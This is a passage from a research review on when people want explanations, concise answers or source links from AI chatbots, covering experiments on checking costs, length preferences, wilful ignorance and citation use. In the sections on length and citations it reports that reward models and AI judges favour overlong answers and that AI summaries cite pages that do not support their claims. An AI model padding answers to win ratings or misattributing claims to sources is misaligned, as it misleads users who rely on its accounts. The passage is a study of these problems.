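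Tran and colleagues found no significant link, on any of the websites in their study, between how people rated a recommendation and whether they opened its explanation. They still conclude that people check disappointing recommendations when a decision is important and pleasing ones when it is not. Among people choosing a home, 79% of those who gave the recommendation two points out of five opened the explanation, compared with 61% of those who gave it five. For restaurants, the shares were 53% and 64%. The conclusion about important decisions fits what Jin and colleagues heard about surprise, but the overall pattern is best treated as an idea to test because the results were not significant.

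Participants in the study's restaurant and tour groups most often opened explanations that pointed out features the recommendation shared with their earlier choices. This is weak evidence that they preferred that type, because they had to click before they could see which type of explanation they would get.

Two studies of preferences found clearer differences between topics. Before the loan experiment described in the previous section, Ramon and colleagues compared explanations for rejected loan applications with explanations for targeted adverts. How much people preferred specific factors to general ones differed between the two. Stakes and bad news probably don't explain this difference, because people preferred specific factors in every version of the loan experiment.

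*Tailoring explanations in conversational recommendations* covers three experiments with 1,429 people, in which a conversational system recommended cameras, smartwatches or headphones. When the recommendation appeared as text, people buying for pleasure preferred an explanation based on other consumers' opinions to one based on expert opinion. People buying for a practical purpose had no clear preference.

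Whether an explanation improves understanding may depend on the task. Schmude and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with interactive explanations, which let users explore how a system behaves. The explanations improved lay people's understanding in an experiment about university admissions but had the opposite effect in one about car insurance. The researchers who ran the car insurance experiment suspected that the results differed because the subjects did, though the two studies may have differed in other ways too.

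In driving, the need for an explanation depends on both the situation and the person. *To Explain or Not to Explain* presents 1,103 video clips with participants' judgements of how necessary it was for a self-driving car to explain its actions. Participants tended to agree about near-crashes but not about ordinary driving or unusual situations, and the need for an explanation also varied with the type of driver. A car could therefore reasonably explain every near-crash without being asked. Otherwise, no single setting would suit every passenger, so explaining only on request seems the safer default.

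### Expertise and thinking style

Everyone in Smith and colleagues' survey saw the same low-stakes situation, so the groups can be compared fairly. Sources were among the top three choices of 72% of users, but only 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders. Builders were more likely than users to say that understanding how an AI tool works was one of the things that mattered most to them. They may have other ways to check an answer, or may be more curious about the technology. The groups were also recruited differently, with most policymakers reached through personal contacts, so their jobs may not explain the whole gap.

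Background also affects whether people know about the documents developers publish and how useful they find them. In the survey, 32% of users had heard of model cards, which are documents that describe a model's performance and limits, compared with 76% of builders. Users who knew of system cards, which are similar documents about a whole AI system, rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

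Knowledge of the subject is different from knowledge of AI. A pharmacist who reads that two drugs both impair clotting can check the claim against what she knows, while most patients need a source or a second opinion. There is little evidence that experts want more explanation, even though they can do more with it. *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (2025) estimated how much weight 120 people gave three considerations when choosing an AI system to predict how long equipment will keep working.

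| Weight in the choice | Low expertise (47 people) | Medium expertise (49 people) | High expertise (24 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 61% | 61% | 58% |
| Effort to set up and use | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Transparency | 16% | 21% | 18% |

The middle group gave transparency the most weight, but every group gave performance far more. The study also split the weight for transparency between visual and structural explanations. Visual explanations received 77% of it from the least expert group and 86% from the most expert, so experts preferred them too. The most expert group had only 24 people, so small differences between groups mean little.

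People don't always understand the format they prefer. Schmude and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay users preferred visual explanations to text but had trouble reading them correctly, so the researchers combined the two. In Jin and colleagues' interviews, seven of the 32 participants struggled with decision trees, diagrams of branching yes-or-no questions. Several people noticed that a list of if-then rules contained basically the same information, and participants found the rules easier to follow.

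Technical training does not solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues cite a study of data scientists who used charts from LIME and SHAP to interpret a model's predictions. The charts often led them to trust the tools too much. Experts may therefore need an explanation of a chart's limits as much as beginners need help reading it.

Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition". People who enjoy such thinking might be expected to want more detail and to use it better. Ramon and colleagues found that a preference for specific over general explanations was related to how deliberately people think. That result is about preferences and doesn't show whether deliberate thinkers make better decisions with the detail they prefer.

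Broad demographic labels look less useful. Tran and colleagues found no significant difference in how often men and women, or Vietnamese and European participants, opened explanations. Researchers can instead group people by the choices they make. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) did this with preferences for ethical properties of AI systems, and found that four groups, each with its own priorities, fitted the data better than three or five. Preferences for explanations may divide people in a similar way, but such groups are statistical summaries of past choices, so a chatbot would still have to find out what a new user wants.

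Whether people receive an explanation alone or in a group also matters. In a later study, *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations to eight focus groups and 12 individuals. The groups made sense of the explanations together, but their discussions relied heavily on social dynamics. Individuals could concentrate better but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. An explanation for a committee may therefore need to be easier to debate than one for a single reader.

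### Matching the form to the task

Worked steps suit mathematics because a reader can check each line against the one before it. The high ratings for the physics answer in Warren and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. Whether steps help readers find errors is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how well those readers know the subject. For code, running a test is often a better check than reading an account of how the model wrote it. Steps are of little use for an isolated fact, such as the date of a treaty, which a reader can confirm through a link to a reliable source but not by reasoning.

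Someone who has been refused a loan needs reasons and, if possible, a way to change or challenge the decision. Ramon and colleagues' results suggest offering both the main factors and what would change the result, since neither was a clear favourite after a refusal.

The case for giving little or no explanation with routine tasks is based mostly on common sense. About 64% of Tran and colleagues' participants opened the explanation for a restaurant, but they were in a study, and many were earning course credit. People in a hurry to find lunch might well behave differently.

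In the table below, "experiment" means researchers varied what people saw and compared their preferences. "Stated" means people asked for something, chose it or rated it highly in a survey, interview or rating task. "Inference" means the entry is a judgement based on related evidence. None of the entries shows that a form of explanation leads to better decisions.

| Task | Likely question | Fitting form |
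|---|---|---|
| Solving a maths or physics problem | Is each step right? (inference) | Worked steps (stated for physics, inference for maths) |
| Writing code | Does it work, and what did it change? (inference) | A short account of the change and a test to run (inference) |
| Looking up a fact | On what evidence? (stated) | A source link (stated) |
| Asking about one's health | On what evidence, and when should I not rely on this? (stated) | Sources, a plain explanation and the limits of the system (stated) |
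| Understanding a refused loan | Why, and what would change the result? (inference) | The main factors and a counterfactual (experiment), with a focus on what the applicant can control (stated) |
| Learning to tell similar things apart | Why this one and not that one? (stated) | A side-by-side comparison (stated) |
| Buying something for pleasure | What do other buyers think? (inference) | A summary of other buyers' opinions (experiment) |
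| Deciding whether an institution should use an AI system | Why does it want the system, or how does the system work? (stated) | A statement of purpose and a plain description (inference) |
| Choosing between AI models | What is each one suitable for, and who has tested it? (inference) | Usage limits and information on testing and governance (stated) |
| Riding in a self-driving car after a near-crash | Why did the car do that? (inference) | An explanation of the car's action (stated), given without a request (inference) |
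| Doing a routine task | Often none (inference) | The answer alone, with more on request (inference) |

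## When do people prefer a short answer or no explanation?

People may skip an explanation because reading it would take more effort than the answer is worth, because it is too long, or because it contains something they would rather not know. A usage log would show an unopened explanation in each case, but shortening the text would get only some of these people to read it.

### When a check costs more than it saves

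In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday "low-cost" software that adapts to its users. Participants could sometimes understand a system without an explanation, and they tended to think that viewing one wasn't worth the effort. In a second study, 14 people kept a diary of their daily use for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. A diary is better evidence of what people want in the moment than a survey that asks whether explanations matter, but 14 people is a very small sample, and both studies long predate today's chatbots.

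Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, generalize this observation. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it with almost no effort, or can solve the problem alone or check the answer. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving or checking against what they would gain from a right answer, often without noticing, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

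A simple formula shows the trade-off. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of errors that a check catches, $C$ the cost of a check and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer. A check saves $p \times d \times L$ on average, so it pays when

$$L > \frac{C}{p \times d}$$

Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and that a check catches 80% of errors and takes three minutes, which the user values at $1.50. Checking 100 answers then costs $150 and catches four of the five errors, or $37.50 per error caught, so checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than that. If a better explanation cuts the check to one minute, or $0.50, the threshold falls to $12.50.

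| Answers that are wrong | Cost of a check | Errors the check catches | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.50 | 80% | $37.50 |
| 5% | $0.50 | 80% | $12.50 |
| 5% | $0.50 | 20% | $50.00 |
| 1% | $0.50 | 80% | $62.50 |

The explanation in the third row is quick to read but rarely exposes a mistake, so it is less worthwhile than the slow check in the first row. The last row shows that as models improve, it makes sense to skip the check for more questions, even though the rare errors that remain can do as much harm as before. The novel reader has nothing to lose, so even a quick check isn't worth the time. The patient with the ibuprofen tablet could lose far more than any figure in the table.

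The formula assumes that users know roughly how often the AI is wrong and how much a mistake would harm them, but many don't. It also leaves out the harm done when checking leads someone to reject a correct answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

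In the first study, the mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares to a side. Without highlights, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlights made no detectable difference at either size, but in the largest mazes they reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, made people more accurate. This fits the account, because a small maze is about as easy to solve as a highlighted route is to check. The fit is imperfect, because the researchers had expected highlights to help in the medium mazes too.

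The second study replaced the highlights with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions described the route just as completely, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlights did, and about as many as people with no explanation. Most chatbot explanations are also prose, and readers who have to work through them line by line may gain as little. A small follow-up used highlights again, but turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

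The researchers then varied the reward. When 114 people could earn $0.50 for each correct maze, they relied less on wrong suggestions than when they could earn $0.01. That agrees with Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but not with Johnson's on bone disease. Half the participants in the maze study had highlights, but the reported result combines them with those who had none, so it doesn't show whether a bigger reward made people use the highlights better.

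The last study measured how much people would pay for explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and getting an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice, moving towards the point where participants found the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So the same people can be willing to pay for some explanations but not others, depending on how hard the problem is and how easily they can use the help.

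Explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, though, because a highlighted route contains everything needed to verify the answer, and a line through a wall is plainly a mistake. A paragraph on why two drugs interact can be fluent and false without containing an obvious error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were idealised and that little was at stake. They also suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. This is plausible, but they proposed it after those results were known, and the maze studies cannot confirm it.

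### Do people like long answers?

Much of the evidence on length comes from people who score answers or vote for the better of two, and they usually favour the longer one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023 in which 1,396 people wrote prompts, received answers from up to four models at once and scored each answer from 1 to 100. Across 29,347 answers, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, compared with other answers to the same prompt. But the median answer was only 57 words long, so the result may show that people prefer a full paragraph to a sentence or two, rather than that they want a full page.

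Longer answers also did better in newer votes, though the effect is small. On Compar:IA, a French government website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one of the answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes in French. After they adjusted for the model, the formatting and the language of each answer, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, or about 52 votes in 100 against an otherwise equal answer. Bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. Length overlaps with several of the other features, so the 8.3% can't be taken as its full effect.

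According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai, which ranks models by similar votes, has adjusted its default leaderboard for length and formatting since May 2025. Such adjustments can overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by being more complete. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the better one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then reversed which answer was longer and had annotators judge the pairs again. They still could not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because longer text may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an answer to a set word count may change its quality.

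Preference is also an unreliable guide to quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer and tended to score worse on measures that matter for safety. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long answers may therefore appeal to people partly because they are persuasive.

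Rating an answer also differs from using it. A rater judges the whole answer, and extra detail can make it look thorough, while a user has to find the part she needs and loses time on every line she doesn't. People in both PRISM and Compar:IA asked their own questions, so they were partly users too, but a vote doesn't record whether the winning answer helped with anything afterwards.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants who received long answers often scanned them for relevant information, while participants in a companion study more often read their answers in full. When the researchers asked about length, people still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

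It is unclear from records of ordinary use whether shorter answers are better. *MemUse* (2026) followed 29 users through 1,270 sessions and found that sessions with longer answers were more satisfying. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in satisfaction. This advantage was smaller when users returned to topics from earlier sessions. Based on the reported estimates, it fell to about 0.11 when the links to earlier sessions were one standard deviation stronger than average. The researchers attribute this to long, generic replies that failed to pick up what the user had mentioned.

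Longer answers may reduce understanding even when they don't reduce satisfaction. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words from the AI was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. The students with the hardest problems may have received the longest replies, so these figures don't show that shorter replies would have helped. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), which examined real conversations, found no consistent link between length alone and difficulty. In conversations about finance, the effect of length depended on how dense with information and how readable the answer was.

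People's requests reveal a preference for short answers more clearly than their average ratings do. Some PRISM participants wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers. Chen and colleagues found that these people gave length less weight when they scored answers, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. People who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. Participants had also rated the importance of general qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but their relative priorities among these did not predict how much they rewarded length. An explicit request for a short answer is therefore better evidence of this preference than a person's stated priorities.

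Chatbots may be wordier than their users want because of how developers train and test them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) finds that many newer chatbots give overlong answers to questions that need only a short one. It also describes earlier work on how reward models, which score answers during training, can learn to favour longer answers even when the extra text doesn't help. Developers also use language models to judge answers, and these models can favour length more than people do. In a test for *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 answers, and in 248 of those cases it chose a long answer over the concise one people preferred.

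Which details an explanation leaves out may matter more than how many. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) generated explanations for a program that infers events, such as illegal fishing, from reports on ships' movements. They showed 123 crowd workers and five industry experts versions at several levels of detail. People mostly preferred the fuller versions, which connected the causes coherently, but did not want the lowest-level steps of logic. They also gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background, and the experts needed less background than the crowd workers. On this evidence, the answer to the patient could drop the definition of a blood clot but should keep the link between the two drugs and bleeding.

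### Avoiding explanations on purpose

People can prefer no explanation even when the one on offer is short, clear and relevant. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on $10,000 loans to two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. Chan would later draw some participants at random and use their choices to decide real loans. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 people, half of them with a bonus that depended on repayment. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, that bonus was $1.00, and the other participants received a fixed $0.50.

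Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the risk rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the ratings but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. A bonus tied to repayment made people more likely to look at the rating and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference in how often the two bonus groups avoided explanations at 8.8 percentage points. The difference was about 10 points when participants had been told that an explanation could help them check the AI for fairness.

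To test whether participants with a repayment bonus disliked extra information in general, Chan hid the borrowers' race and gender and instead showed whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The gap between the groups almost vanished, although participants could still skip the explanation. The gap also shrank when Chan described the explanation as covering only financial factors. This is strong evidence that participants with the bonus were avoiding possible signs of discrimination, and not merely the effort of reading.

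Participants had a motive to avoid the explanation. When it showed that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower, they were more likely to depart from the AI's recommendation. Altiorem reports that equal treatment of the two borrowers became 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more common, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants who looked might have to choose between a fair decision and their bonus, a choice they could avoid facing by following the AI without looking. Chan calls this pattern wilful ignorance.

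Participants could pay a small sum to reduce the bonus of another decision-maker who had followed a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating.

The experiment complicates the finding that people want explanations more when stakes are high. The stakes for borrowers were the same whichever bonus participants received, but giving participants more to gain from repayment led them to seek fewer explanations. The bonuses were tiny and the participants were recruited online, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a bank, where staff may have more to gain but also have professional duties.

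In a second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) removed the conflict over fairness and found that people can also turn down explanations because they misjudge their value. Chan planned for 1,000 participants. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and the application showed a two-year employment gap. Participants stated how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent the gap on accredited training and had not lost a job, and stated a price again.

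Participants learned for free that the AI had been trained on data in which such gaps usually meant dismissal. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation could show whether the gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the AI had probably misread the gap, and participants had good reason to doubt its prediction. If the main reason was something else, such as a low income, the free information gave them little reason to doubt the label. Yet the price participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when they received a short guide that walked them through the two possibilities.

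Everyone stated a first price before learning about the training, so fading curiosity could explain some of the fall. But people with the guide stated their prices in the same order, and theirs rose. They may have taken the guide as a hint that Chan expected higher bids, which would exaggerate the rise. Still, many people most likely felt better informed and so felt less need for an explanation, even though it had become more useful to them.

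A chatbot user could make the same mistake. Suppose the patient already takes a medicine that protects her stomach. She might decide that the warning about ibuprofen doesn't apply to her and skip the explanation. She would then not learn that ibuprofen also impairs clotting, which the stomach medicine doesn't prevent.

### Does refusing an explanation mean not needing one?

Sometimes it does, as with the novel reader. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy may also reasonably prefer a more reliable system to one that explains more. In some experiments, people made better decisions with unexplained advice.

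But the maze studies show that an explanation can seem unnecessary when it is only poorly presented. Highlighting the route helped people catch errors. If researchers had tested only written directions for the same route, they might have concluded that explanations were useless for mazes. A developer whose users ignore an explanation can make the same content quicker to check. If more people then use it, the effort of checking was probably the obstacle.

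Testing whether people avoid explanations requires a different method. Chan replaced race and gender with phone numbers, which changed what an explanation could reveal but left people free to skip it. A similar comparison in a workplace could show whether staff skip explanations because they are short of time or because they would rather not know. Giving them a guide like the one in the second experiment could show whether they understand what an explanation would add to what they already know.

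The person who declines an explanation may also not be the one who needs it. A loan officer's lack of interest in an explanation doesn't show whether the borrower, who is harmed by a biased rating, needs one. A bank that stopped producing explanations because its staff rarely opened them would be letting people with a reason to avoid explanations decide for everyone else.

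## Do people use source links, and do the links help them?

The patient with the ibuprofen tablet can check a chatbot's warning against the warfarin leaflet only if the answer links to the leaflet and she opens the link. In recorded conversations, chatbots refer to evidence far more often than they link to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of messages from two public collections. Each pair consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 pairs, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Of these answers, 31.9% referred to an outside authority, with words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address.

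The real gap is probably smaller. Biswas and Lin searched for phrases that suggest authority, and in a small manual check about a third of the matches were mistaken. Without those, the first figure would be about 21%. The records also leave out some of what users saw. Perplexity, a search engine, normally lists its sources, yet 39.8% of its answers that seemed to cite something had no source in the record. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no comparable field for sources.

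In 28.7% of the replies, users checked the answer, for example by asking "What is your source?", or challenged it. In the rest, they carried on. Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged answers at least 70% of the time. Users checked and challenged answers with a web address more often than answers without one. Links may prompt users to question answers, but sceptical users may also get more links because they ask for them.

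The records don't show whether anyone opened a link or looked elsewhere. A patient who read the leaflet, found that it agreed and moved on to her next question would count as accepting the answer. If she left to read the leaflet and never came back, she would not count at all, because each pair needs a reply from the user. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only asks the system that made the claim. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people express doubt to a chatbot, and they may verify its answers more or less often than that.

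### How often people open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing data of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and shows above the search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to these pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

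The 1% is approximate because the researchers could not see the participants' screens. They repeated the searches in April and checked whether the next page each person had visited was among the first three sources in the new summary. This method misses clicks on other sources and on any that had changed since the original search. But even if it missed half of all clicks, the true rate would be only 2%.

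People may click less when they see a summary because they asked an easier question. The difference in clicks remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but other causes are still possible. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives stronger evidence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the summaries in that experiment reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied. Fewer clicks are not always a loss, since someone who wants to know when a match starts has little reason to visit a website.

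When asked, people claim to click much more often. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), which discusses the institute's news survey, puts the share at 4%, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

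The two figures are compatible. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week. Since 42% of 10% is about 4%, the figure is low mostly because few people get news from chatbots. It isn't evidence that chatbot users are less willing to click than search engine users.

The gap between 42% and 1% is harder to explain away, although the two studies cover different products and people. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news is probably interested in news, while an AI Overview appears whether or not the user wants one. The Reuters Institute also warns that respondents may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts.

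### What links and explanations do to reliance

The preliminary study by Kim and colleagues suggested that links could help. Its 16 participants used ChatGPT to answer a general factual question, a health or legal question, and a maths problem. They then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. The final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, though participants became more confident in 19.

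Sources seemed more useful than further conversation. Over both attempts, participants gave the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT's was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, until they saw in a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

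For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults and gave each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question. Its answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves, and nobody told them that Theta was right only half the time.

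The first two columns of figures below are results from the experiment. The last two show how often participants would be right if they kept accepting answers at those rates and Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants right, if Theta is right 50% of the time | Participants right, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
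|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

An explanation alone raised participants' acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The 6.2-point rise is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the links' effects on right and wrong answers is. When participants saw both links and an explanation, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw neither.

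People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. People who know something about a subject might react differently.

The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right. Based on the acceptance rates in the table, users decide correctly most often with links alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, links with an explanation do better, because rejecting a right answer is then the more common mistake. Today's chatbots are well above 57% on most everyday questions, which favours showing both. But users would then accept more of the rare wrong answers, which matter most to someone about to take medicine.

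Participants also rated how well each answer was justified, from 1 to 7. With an explanation and no links, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51, so people did not distinguish sound explanations from false ones. With links and no explanation, the scores were 4.45 and 3.90. The links evidently helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although they still rated answers with explanations higher.

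Of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers, 3 contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so some of this difference may be due to the questions. The effect was also notably small, given that readers could find the error about Brazil by dividing one population by the other.

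### Who benefited from the links?

Every participant saw four answers with links, but most never opened one. Overall, people opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them. In the preliminary study, where a researcher was watching, the figure was 64%. In the main experiment, 45 of the 308 participants opened links every time they could, and they accounted for more than half of all link opening.

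Participants opened links about as often for right answers (164 times) as for wrong ones (154 times), so they were not reserving their checks for the answers that needed them. The checks did help when Theta was wrong:

| When Theta was wrong | Participants who were right |
|---|---|
| No links shown | 19.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 37.0% |

The cases in the last row, where participants opened a source, make up a quarter of those with links but account for more than half of the improvement over answers with no links. Some of that improvement may not come from the links, since careful people are more likely to open a source and might have done better anyway. Even after opening a source, participants accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have opened the wrong one of the three sources or failed to find the relevant sentence.

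People who didn't open any links also did slightly better than people who had none to open. This is surprising if links only make people more willing to accept an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may prompt slower thinking, and participants did spend longer on answers that had them. Each participant saw some answers with links and some without, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. That would also help explain why people rejected more right answers without links, but it can't explain why they accepted more wrong ones.

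With links, people accepted fewer wrong answers but were more confident on average. Their average confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong.

### Does the position of the links matter?

A reader may ignore a source because it is hard to reach. *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of showing sources. Its 372 participants each wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, using a chatbot that gave information with numbered citations. They had to send the chatbot at least four messages and cite at least four sources, so they had more reason than most users to look at the links.

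| Design | Where the details of a source appear | Sources opened per message | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | In a list that opens when the user clicks a button | 0.9 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a box that pops up when the pointer is over a citation | 0.3 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | 0.5 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the text, level with each citation | 0.5 | 52 seconds |

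In every design, people opened fewer than one source per message, although the chatbot showed them about 26 citations over the session. They mostly skimmed the citations by moving the pointer over them. People with the collapsible list opened the most sources, perhaps because they could see the least without clicking. People with the hover card clicked the least, probably because its preview of the title, web domain and a short extract often seemed enough. Such a preview can show the patient whether an answer relies on an official leaflet or an internet forum, but it is less likely to contain the sentence she needs to check the claim about ibuprofen.

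The design had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it. It may have affected their essays, which a language model scored for critical thinking. People with the sidebar scored lower than people with the collapsible list when the chatbot cited few sources, but higher when it cited many. Based on the rounded estimates, the two groups would score the same at about 18 citations. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar helped people keep track of many sources at once. But they tested several outcomes, and the number of citations depended partly on what people asked, so another experiment should test the idea before anyone designs around it. The essay scores also don't measure whether participants noticed errors.

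### When the source doesn't support the claim

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta was wrong. Real systems don't guarantee this. They can cite a source that doesn't exist, or one that exists but doesn't support the claim. The second error is harder to notice because the link works and the page may be on the right topic.

In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the claims in the summaries. They entered 55,393 trending searches and got 7,583 summaries, from which they extracted 98,020 separate claims. A language model compared the claims with the text of the cited pages and found support for 89.0%, though sometimes only in vaguer terms. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers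 agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

At that rate, a typical summary of 13 claims contains one or two that its sources don't support. The figure for claims that the sources don't mention may be too high, because the researchers left out social media pages. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone received about 13% of the citations, and a video might have contained the missing support. But the test was also lenient, because it counted a claim as supported if any cited page backed it up. The median summary had eight sources, so a user who opened only one could easily miss the page that supported a given claim.

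Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, but that a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims. A user who sees the name of a well-known hospital beside a sentence still has to check that the linked page supports the sentence.

AI citations are worse for harder questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three AI models on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Almost all the papers they cited existed, except those from one model, which gave few real citations. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% didn't support it. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the share depends on the judge. People who ask such questions are often specialists who can recognise a poor match, but a lay reader might take any biomedical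 paper as confirmation.

Systems that search the web at length and write long reports also vary widely in citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes one benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, which took 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These percentages measure different things on different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against the 89.0% for AI Overviews, but they all show that a working link does not guarantee a good citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that when they searched more deeply, their citations became less accurate while more superficial measures of citation quality stayed the same, so a user who judged a report by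 whether its links worked would not notice the decline.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

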